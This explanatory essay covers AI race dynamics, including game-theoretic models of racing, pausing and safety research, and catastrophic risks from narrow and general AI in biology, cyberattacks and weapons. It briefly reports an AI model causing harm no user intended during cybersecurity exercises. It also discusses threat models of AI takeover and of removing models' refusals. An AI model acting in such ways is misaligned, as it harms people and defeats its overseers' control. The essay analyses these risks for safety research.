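Some researchers object to calling AI development a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could undermine cooperation on responsible development. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post on LessWrong, disputes the common argument that "they" will build superintelligence if "we" don't. Readers can use its sliders to enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom.

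In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Whether AI development fits that pattern depends on how the gain from racing compares with the added risk. Suppose racing against a rival that holds back gains a developer 10 but adds a 20% chance of a disaster that it rates at −100. The expected loss of 20 outweighs the gain, so a developer that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same. If the rival is already racing and has created most of that danger, joining in adds little to it and avoids coming second. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are therefore stable outcomes. Which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other, so telling everyone that a race is under way can start one. The online experiment gives this some support, since people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had just done so.

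The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) finds that competition sharpens the choice between speed and safety, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Countries face a similar choice if they think others are not taking comparable measures. Tan points to the safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024 and complained that release schedules came before safety.

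Companies also show more caution than the bleakest models predict. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, bitter rivals who were nearly level would take almost no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, yet both reported slowing some of their training for safety reasons in 2026. Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence of how well these work over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up.

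A company that calls for a slowdown could mean it and still race, though a sceptic can point out that the call requires no sacrifice while everyone keeps going. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company would prefer a slower race for all but loses out if it slows down alone. One of the experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that the industry could do some "very easy things" to make the race less intense. One suggestion was for developers to form a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, through which they would police each other and share safety research.

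## Narrow AI that could cause a catastrophe first

In the race models, the danger comes when somebody deploys a general AI, but a less capable system might cause a catastrophe before then. An AI only has to be good in one domain to do enormous harm there. Building such a system ought to be easier than building a general AI, which has to be good at nearly everything, and much easier than building a safe general AI. If the easiest systems arrive first, people will have to get through some years of dangerous narrow AI before anyone can build a general AI, let alone a safe one.

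The subset argument applies here too. General AIs that are good enough at biology to be dangerous are a subset of all systems with that skill, so the easiest of those systems to build, narrow or general, takes no more work than the easiest equally skilled general AI.

This reasoning has two gaps. First, the dangerous level of skill may be far above the human level, in which case a general AI that only matches people could arrive before any system reaches that level. Second, the easiest dangerous system to build may not be narrow. If the easiest way to get an expert-level hacking system is to train a model on everything people have written, the first dangerous hacking system will be a general-purpose model.

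### Beating the world's defenses in one domain

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sorted possible disasters by the power of the AI involved, from narrow AI, through "young" AI slightly above the human level, to mature AI that has already taken over the world. Their list for narrow AI includes accidents in critical infrastructure, computer viruses with some AI in them, drone armies, dangerous biotechnology and faulty nuclear warning systems. They pointed out that a narrow system can be superhuman in its own domain, so it could be extremely dangerous if its strength lies in something that can hurt people.

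They counted only human extinction or the end of civilization as a catastrophe, and doubted that an AI virus attacking one kind of target would cause one. They worried more about many viruses at once, or a single one that could infect almost every computerized machine. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies might be able to prepare, but a coordinated surprise attack would leave them no time.

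Their timeline relied on a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. On that schedule, narrow AI would have had more than forty years to do damage before broader AI arrived. But general-purpose models that can do a day's skilled work arrived less than ten years after the survey.

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Kaj Sotala, who studied AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, set out several ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over people. For that to happen, he wrote, an AI's "level in some offensive capability must overcome humanity's defensive capabilities", a line Turchin quotes in *Narrow AI Nanny*. So whether a system is dangerous depends partly on how good people's defenses are. Suppose a program finds a hundred new weaknesses in hospital computers every week. It is a nuisance if hospitals fix each one within a day, but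 it could shut down health care across a continent if they take a year.

Two years later, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) used the term "crucial capabilities" for the few skills that matter most, such as computer attacks, biological warfare and social manipulation. An AI with one of them could be fairly stupid in other ways. Sotala also set a lower threshold for concern than a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to dominate the world. He defined a "major strategic advantage" as enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. According to his chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, crucial capabilities could appear anywhere on the path from near-term narrow AI to superintelligence.

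An AI might also try to take power by itself before it has improved itself enormously, though many people expected the improvement to come first. AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, pointed out that the order depends on whether AIs first become good at programming AIs or at taking over the world. He saw no strong reason to expect programming to come first, since AIs could not yet do it well. This part of his argument is much weaker now, because models write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

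The rest of his argument is fairly reassuring. An AI that had not greatly improved itself would have a smaller advantage over people, so its attempt to take over would be more likely to fail, and trying to contain it would be more worthwhile. People would also be more likely to see the danger coming.

### Biology

Protein design tools are clearly narrow, since they do little besides propose new protein molecules. Companies that make DNA to order have an important safeguard against misuse, which is software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (October 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether design tools could defeat this software. They took 72 harmful proteins, including toxins, and used freely available tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions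 that might still work. The screening programs missed many of them. After the researchers worked with the programs' makers on a patch, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful. A toxin also can't spread from person to person, which limits the damage it could do. Still, a narrow tool had created a gap in the world's defenses, much as the ordering claim predicts, and the defenders closed most of it because they found it first.

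General models raise a different concern, that they might coach untrained people. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either access to mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. The AI made no significant difference. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the other group.

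Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of December 2026.

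In biology, then, the system that weakened a safeguard was narrow, but only a skilled person can get much out of it. A general model might eventually supply that skill and operate the narrow tool itself. The danger would then come from the combination, and only once the general model was good enough.

### Computer attacks

Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, is the standard example of software that causes physical destruction. It was highly specialized and used no modern AI. Turchin and Denkenberger expected its successors to contain some narrow AI, which would adapt the virus to many kinds of hardware and write convincing emails without fully understanding language.

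Attackers got general-purpose language models instead. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. Nippon.com reported in November that Japan's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

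The Japanese figures cover breaches of every kind. AI probably played a part in many of them, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many. The British agency also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The attackers have found more places where people neglected security, but by Sotala's test they have not overcome the world's defenses.

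Worse attacks are imaginable. Turchin and Denkenberger noted that power, transport and food production increasingly stop when their computers do, and that nuclear plants and dams become dangerous when nobody maintains them. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI agents built for military cyberattacks are a catastrophic risk in their own right. Armed forces have much more money than criminals and can spend years preparing an attack.

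The systems behind the autumn attacks are general rather than narrow. A model that writes good programs can usually find flaws in other people's, and developers spend billions of dollars on the first skill. The same kind of model can also do harm that no user intended, as Claude Mythos 5 did during its cybersecurity exercises. Somebody could build a specialized attack agent, but it would probably be easiest to start with a general model.

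### Autonomous weapons

A drone that recognizes a tank and flies into it uses narrow AI. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported on Ukrainian drones that steer themselves during the final approach, after a person has picked the target. Jamming often cuts an ordinary drone's radio link to its pilot just before impact. With self-steering software, the share of drones that reached their targets rose from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

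A large improvement in hitting tanks is still far short of a global catastrophe. Reaching Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths with drones that kill one person at a time would take millions of them. Only a state could build that many, and other states would probably notice. Turchin and Denkenberger thought small killer drones were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe directly. They thought it more likely that a drone arms race would make the world less stable. Countries face fewer barriers to escalating a drone war than a nuclear one, and an attacker could hide who sent the drones or make someone else look responsible.

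Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examined two ways military AI could lead to a global catastrophe. The first was a swarm of autonomous weapons, though they also discussed barriers that make such a catastrophe less likely. The second was the use of AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems. They thought this could raise the risk of nuclear war in six ways.

A narrow automated system has already come close to causing a nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The system could have started a war without having any general intelligence. Sotala similarly points out that whoever commands a nuclear arsenal can start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

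This danger is also easier for governments to recognize than most. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, nuclear-armed states have publicly indicated that they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. But an officer could still trust an AI's summary of the radar data, and neither side can easily check what software the other uses.

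*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI may make the world more dangerous by helping people invent weapons than by guiding the weapons, and predicts that AI research will find cheaper and more lethal ways to cause mass destruction. A narrow tool could help with part of that work, but an AI that did most of it would have to be fairly general, because research involves reading, planning, experimenting and fixing what goes wrong.

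### What is left of the ordering

The claim that narrow AI comes first fits weapons best, biology less well, and computer attacks worst. Dangerous skills have appeared before full general AI, which is consistent with the subset argument, but many of them appeared in broad models rather than narrow ones.

Turchin and Denkenberger had good reasons to expect otherwise in 2017. The most impressive AI of the time could only play Go, and it was natural to imagine a similarly specialized AI that excelled at breaking into computers. But training on an enormous range of text and code produced many skills at once, and investors would pay far more for a model that could do most office work than for one that could do a single job. As a result, the most heavily funded route to a dangerous skill was through general models.

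In some domains, narrow AI could still become capable of causing a catastrophe before general AI does. Turchin mentions the machines that helped the Allies break the German Enigma codes in the Second World War, which gave one side an enormous advantage even though they did only one narrow task. He also hopes that a lead in narrow AI could give someone the power to stop dangerous projects. A domain with plenty of specialized data and a clear measure of success, such as protein design, is a likely place for another surprise.

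The change makes it harder to ban dangerous systems while keeping useful ones. Countries would lose little by outlawing a program that is good only at attacking computers, but a model that finds flaws for attackers can also fix them for a bank, so outlawing it would mean losing something valuable. However, only a few companies can train the strongest general models, and they can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious customers. These safeguards help only until anyone can download a similar model.

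### When the user means harm

An AI that follows its user's intentions perfectly can still help commit mass murder if the user intends it. Better alignment in this sense would help the attacker, because the system would make fewer mistakes. Turchin and Denkenberger say that methods for controlling superintelligent AI would probably not work on narrow AI, since a narrow system depends mainly on the people who use it.

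An AI that acted on human values would refuse to help, and a model trained well to refuse would do so at least most of the time. But a murderer can try another model if one refuses, and anyone who has downloaded a model can train the refusals out of it. The attackers in the British report used cheap open models, perhaps for this reason.

People can also do great harm while believing they mean well. *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, a forum post, argues that whoever controls a very powerful AI may use it selfishly while persuading themselves that everybody benefits. It cites evidence that ordinary people behave much worse when their circumstances change and they no longer expect to be punished, so sincere promises made beforehand are weak protection. One reader suggested having the developers fix the AI's goals while other people watched, before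 the AI gave them any power. That might work for a single project, but it does nothing about narrow tools that thousands of people can use for whatever they like.

### Less time for safe general AI

If narrow AI can cause a catastrophe, each year spent making general AI safe carries its own risk. Turchin and Denkenberger expected mature biotechnology to give thousands of people dangerous tools, and thought humanity might be unable to control them without some form of superintelligent AI. In their view, delaying such an AI for decades would increase the other risks.

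Suppose a developer can build general AI now with a 40% chance of disaster, or wait five years and reduce that to 20%. Suppose also that a safe general AI would end the danger from narrow AI at once. If narrow AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year in the meantime, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 76%. At 10% a year, waiting lowers the chance of a good outcome to 47%. The two choices offer the same chance at about 5.6% a year.

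There is no sign so far of a risk as high as 5.6% a year, but the evidence is limited and the models keep improving. The argument also has an unimpressive track record. The Singularity Institute's founders once hurried to build AI partly because they feared a nanotechnology war, which has not happened.

A better objection to hurrying is that the calculation assumes the risk from narrow AI is the same whether developers rush or wait. If the dangerous skills mostly come with general models, rushing makes those skills arrive sooner. A slower pace also gives hospitals, power companies and DNA synthesis companies longer to improve their defenses. The case for hurrying is strongest for dangers that would grow even if work on general AI stopped, such as those from specialized biological tools.

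### Whether one success is enough

The protection one careful project provides depends on how much damage a careless one can do. Yudkowsky sorted strategies for dealing with AI risk by how many people have to cooperate. A *local* strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money to complete a particular task. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large group to cooperate, such as most AI researchers or most countries. A *unanimous* strategy fails if anyone refuses. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics. He considered unanimous strategies impossible.

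People can't choose freely among these strategies. A majoritarian strategy works if no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and if a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. Laws and shared safety methods then have time to work, as they do with ordinary crime. Yudkowsky stressed that whether a single defector can do catastrophic damage is a fact about the technology, which people can no more choose than the speed of light.

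A local strategy can work even if a single AI could destroy humanity, provided that the first AI to pass some threshold determines the outcome. *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose* quotes the two conditions he gave. The first AI past the threshold must be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and to prevent hostile AIs from appearing or doing harm if it is friendly. In his example, two AIs work out, three days apart, how to design proteins. The first gains advanced nanotechnology six hours before its rival and uses it to disable the rival's research.

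In the worst case, a single AI can destroy humanity but no AI can stop people from building more. Everybody then has to be careful forever. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, since anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. He thought this combination was unlikely with superintelligence, because an AI strong enough to destroy humanity could probably also stop its rivals.

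Narrow AI seems more likely than general AI to cause harm that a friendly counterpart can't prevent. A tool for designing a pathogen might help somebody kill millions of people, but a friendly copy of the same tool has no way to find that person and stop them. Yudkowsky observed that attack usually takes less sophistication than defense. People had guns for centuries before they had bulletproof vests, and used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine. The DNA-screening patch and the British advice on computer security suggest that defenders can sometimes keep up, at least when they get a warning and act on it.

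### One percent a year

Even a small risk grows quickly when many people can cause a catastrophe. If each actor with a dangerous system independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of getting through a year safely with n actors is 0.99^n. The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet.

| Actors | Catastrophe within 1 year | Catastrophe within 10 years | Time until the risk reaches 50% |
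|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% | 69 years |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63% | 7 years |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.99% | 8 months |

If one of the hundred actors becomes perfectly safe, the yearly risk of catastrophe falls from 63.4% to 63.0%. If ninety do, it falls to 9.6%. That would be an extraordinary success for a majoritarian strategy, but it would still leave an even chance of catastrophe within seven years. Cutting every actor's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% would help about as much, and better defenses could do this for all of them at once, including those who mean harm.

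The 1% is only an illustration, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests it is too high for some actors. The nine states that have these weapons today have held them for a combined 500 years or so. If each state had a 1% chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of having avoided one for so long would be under 1%. Either the world has been very lucky or the real figure is much lower. But fear of retaliation can restrain states because they have cities to lose, and it would do little to restrain a small group that nobody could identify.

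The actors also may not be independent. If a hundred groups use the same downloaded model, a flaw in it could make them all dangerous at once, and a good safeguard could stop most of them. A first disaster that killed fewer people might frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk afterwards.

### Other people's AI

Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Oxford, applied the same reasoning to general AI. In *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), he warned that accidental misuse of very powerful systems is likely to cause a catastrophe over many uses, even if each use is fairly safe. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), he added that if every project carries some risk, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially until something ends the period of risk. By "fast takeoff" he meant an AI improving itself to superintelligence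 very quickly.

He looked for strategies that would hold up if governments took over or restricted AI projects, and that allowed for the extra work of making AI safe. They also had to cope with the many projects that would be unable or unwilling to do that work. He found four kinds that might plausibly succeed:

- *International coordination*, in which countries agree to control dangerous projects everywhere.
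- *A sovereign AI*, which acts on its own judgement on a global scale and prevents disasters itself.
- *An AI-empowered project*, in which people stay in charge and use a powerful AI to stop other projects.
- *Some other decisive technological advantage*, which gives its owners the same power without general AI.

All four deal with other people's AI, which alignment research alone does not. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls a solution local if it makes one AI safe, and global if it covers every AI on Earth. Aligning a model is local, and so is keeping it in a sealed computer. An earlier draft, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, lists "AI alignment is a local, not a global, solution" among its main points.

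("Local" has another meaning here than in Yudkowsky's scheme. He called a strategy local if one group could carry it out, even if the result protected the whole world.)

A dangerous AI might follow soon after the first safe one. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about a hundred teams were trying to build general AI and would all succeed within two years of one another. If their finishing dates were evenly spread, they would finish about seven days apart. The estimate is crude, and there are far fewer leading companies today. But even if the gap were six months, the first team would have only that long to deal with the others.

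A local solution could become global if governments agreed to require it everywhere, or if the first AI to use it became so powerful that no others mattered. Turchin and colleagues also suggest giving safety methods to every developer or selling them as a service. That helps with developers who neglect safety because it is expensive, but not with those who want a weapon.

They sort global solutions by how many advanced AIs the world ends up with. There could be none, if countries enforce a ban, one, if the first AI prevents the rest, or many that police one another and act together against any rogue AI. They also consider people merging with AI or controlling it from within. The policing network works only if attacks are difficult enough for the other AIs to respond in time, which is the same condition that Yudkowsky set for majoritarian strategies.

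A disaster caused by narrow AI might change what governments are willing to do. Turchin and colleagues thought that hardly anyone would support a world authority with the power to destroy AI laboratories based only on a theory. They thought such an authority might become possible only after a spectacular accident, such as a narrow AI virus taking control of hundreds of airplanes and crashing them into nuclear power plants. Smaller epidemics of AI viruses, each stronger than the last, might also serve as a warning. But they noted that nobody had agreed on what would count as a credible alarm, so governments could watch the damage grow for years without deciding to act.

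## When rivals have reason to slow down together

Fear of a disaster may be enough to make governments and companies slow down before one happens, if each expects its rivals to slow down too. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused as well. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

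If both men meant what they said, each company will stop if the other does, so they face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### How fear changes the game

Suppose two developers can each race or pause. Leaving disasters aside, each gets 6 if both pause and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Racing also risks a disaster that hits both of them, with a probability of 10% if one races and 15% if both do. What a developer can expect depends on how bad it thinks the disaster would be:

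| What happens | Disaster costs 20 | Disaster costs 60 | Disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| It pauses, its rival races | −2 | −6 | −10 |
| Both race | 1 | −5 | −11 |

If a disaster means a loss of 20, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 6 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 60, each does best by copying its rival, so they have a coordination problem. If the loss is 100, pausing is better even if the rival races. The best strategy changes at losses of 40 and 80. Unlike in Tan's model, fear of disaster deters developers here, because each one that pauses lowers the risk.

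Some races are not dilemmas, because the rivals would gain nothing by agreeing to be safe. In the online game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, two players who always chose Unsafe would have averaged 68 points each if there had been no risk of losing them, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe. Agreeing to be safe therefore helps both players only if constant unsafe play carries more than a 13% chance of losing everything.

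In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to two states deciding whether to build superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of researchers, and that pausing carries none. As the harm it expects from a catastrophe grows, each state can go from refusing to stop racing, to being willing to stop if the other does, to preferring a pause whatever the other does. A pause is also easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if neither state is sure that superintelligence can be built.

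They describe one more possibility, which they call "Subversion". The state in front is afraid of a catastrophe and likely to win anyway, so it pauses. The state behind is less afraid, sees its chance and races. Fear has to be shared to produce a joint pause, and what counts is how dangerous each government believes superintelligence to be. Roussel and colleagues think that belief is growing, but concede that the room for a moratorium still looks limited. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.)

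*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing is in a country's own interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that leaders who see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and catastrophe as a possible later one, may act to avoid the certain loss. In the table, leaders weigh both losses by their probabilities, which frightened people often don't do.

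### When a profit-seeking firm stops

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* advance their technology at the same speed until they stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. A disaster would end all profits permanently, and its hazard rate depends on how advanced the leading technology is. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

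If a little more development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 5% and carries a 3% chance of ending them, the firm continues developing. If the chance is 6%, it stops. In general, the firm stops once the proportional gain in profits falls below the hazard rate, which here is the chance that further development ends those profits.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, while the hazard rate starts at 10% a year and grows by 40% a year. The hazard overtakes the gain after about four years. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop then, because a firm that stops first knows its rival will notice and no longer find it worthwhile to go on alone.

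By that time the firms have run a 63% risk of disaster, and they would have preferred to stop earlier. If each firm's progress lowers the other's profits at a rate of 25% a year, each gains only 25% a year when both advance. Two firms that could agree on a date to stop would therefore choose one about 2.3 years in, with an accumulated risk of 31%. Watching each other prevents an endless race, but in this example the firms run twice the risk they would have chosen together. Neither figure includes harm to the public.

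Things get worse if a firm learns only later that its rival has stopped. Whoever stops first then loses ground for a while, and the danger continues because the rival is still going. Fudenberg and Koh work out how much delay is tolerable when the hazard rate is constant and already above the gain from going on:

longest tolerable average delay = (λ − α + β) / (rα)

Here λ is the hazard rate, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r the rate at which it discounts future profits. In the paper's example, λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1. If those are yearly rates, firms can tolerate an average delay of up to 15 years. This limit is very long because a hazard rate of 1 a year is enormous. With λ at 0.55, β at 0.05 and r at 0.5, the longest average delay they can tolerate is about five months.

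With a longer delay, endless racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing course alone. If they do race endlessly, a disaster is certain to happen eventually. Stopping together is still an equilibrium. With a shorter delay, the firms always stop eventually.

Distrust can remove the good outcome. Suppose each firm is unsure whether its rival is sensible or will never stop. With the original numbers and an average delay of two years, two sensible firms race forever if each puts the chance that the other is sensible below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, endless racing becomes steadily less likely, and at 50% it happens less than 5% of the time.

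Faster news that a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop together. If each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is sensible, they can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years on average. When the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. When the delay is below about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and rely on the rival to follow.

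These results assume that the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if existing systems remain dangerous, firms respond to how fast the danger is growing instead of how great it is. A severe but steady danger then gives them no reason to stop, since they face it either way.

### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the same two economists wrote in September 2026, lets the danger persist and adds safety research. Firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research steadily raises the safe level, which is the capability that people can handle without risk, at speed g, where 1 is the top speed of development. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the safe level, and the hazard rises with the distance.

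Suppose both firms start exactly at the safe level. If they pace, they advance at speed g and face no risk. If they race, they advance at speed 1 and leave safety further and further behind. As before, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits when it races, and β the rate at which its rival's lowers them. When both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β, and when both pace, they grow at g(α − β). Let h be the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is with the real, rising one. For each unit of current profit, the two courses are worth:

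pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + h − (α − β))

The course with the smaller denominator is worth more, so joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when:

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth the two firms give up by slowing down together. In one of the paper's examples, rescaled to yearly rates, α is 20%, β is 10%, r is 30% and g is one half. Pacing then pays better than racing once the effective hazard is above 5% a year. At 9%, pacing is worth 4 years of current profits and racing is worth 3.45.

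That does not mean the firms will pace. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, which is 10% a year in the example, because its rival's progress keeps lowering its profits. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard passes 10%. Pacing is an equilibrium above 5%, so either outcome can last between 5% and 10%. If a firm with a one-year lead slows down at a 9% hazard until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the firm ends up with 3.40 years of profits instead of 3.45, a small loss but enough to deter it from trying.

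Faster safety research lowers both limits. If g rises to three quarters, they fall to 2.5% and 5%, so the endless race is no longer an equilibrium at a constant hazard rate of 9%. So safety research can make rivals more willing to slow down, as well as make their systems safer.

The lower limit is less comforting for everyone else. A hazard rate of 4% a year means a one-in-three chance of disaster within a decade, yet these firms would still race because they count only their own profits. They may also fail to pace if they start too far above the safe level, since waiting for safety to catch up takes too long and is itself dangerous.

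Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals can see a firm's new models only when it releases them, the firm can race in private and build a lead before anybody responds. With the numbers above and a constant hazard rate of 9%, firms can sustain pacing if the gap between building a model and releasing it is no more than six years. At 6%, the limit is only about ten months. Placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the gap.

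### What a common rule might achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan numerically models a race between three companies. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the programming side of machine learning until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the knowledge it produces makes all later systems less dangerous. Under a common rule, every company devotes the same share of its computing power to capability research, set at the level that is best for the companies as a group.

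| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The gap is so large because a racing company will wait another month only if that lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas under the common rule 0.25 points is enough. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of the 8.3 points. Another 0.5 comes from each company counting only a third of the danger its speed creates. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

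One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If only one company cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves. Putting more computing power into safety without limiting speed also has a modest effect. If all three companies raise safety research from 5% to 25%, they also race faster, and the risk falls to 54%. With a common rule and the same share for safety, the risk would be 4.1%.

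The model's most surprising result is that if every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also move every company forward, so the company doing the research would bear the full danger of its own speed. In practice, companies would publish late or hold some findings back. Publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse them, and the model includes neither group.

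The model's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% on capability research. The model's own results, such as the 69 months and the 5.8%, show what happens when the rules change. These results depend heavily on how much safety researchers learn from extra time, because if they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger. The model's learning rate comes from another assumption, that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

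If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and a racing company asks for 1.7 points per month instead of 8.3. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the period, which favors the case for moving through it slowly.

### Sharing methods, projects and winnings

A shared rule requires everyone's consent, but a company could also try to make the race less dangerous on its own, most simply by giving away its safety methods. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* suggests that this may not always help. Suppose a reckless developer will accept up to a 20% risk of disaster. It waits while the risk is 30%, but launches once a shared safety method cuts the risk to 15%.

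In Gan's model the same effect exists but is weaker. When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the companies speed up, so the risk falls from 75% to 66% instead of the 63% it would reach if they kept their speed. Across the larger improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. Sharing safety methods therefore looks worthwhile among companies already racing. The worry applies mainly to developers holding back out of fear.

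Merging projects removes a rival. In Gan's model, going from three racing companies to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, but each company keeps its own computing power, which a real merger would pool. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) argues that pooling computing power, data and research brings the dangerous systems closer and leaves less time for safety work. It proposes a broker that arranges such deals, charges for the added risk and spends the money on alignment research. The scheme works only if that research doesn't also improve capabilities, which is hard to guarantee.

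A firm with no rivals can also go too far. In the four-year example from *Racing to Ruin*, such a firm would stop at the same date as competing firms, after taking the same 63% risk, because it gains just as much from continuing. Merging helps most when competition is the reason firms move fast.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by developers to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing the race would then matter less, because the winner would keep a smaller share of those profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its rivals' enmity.

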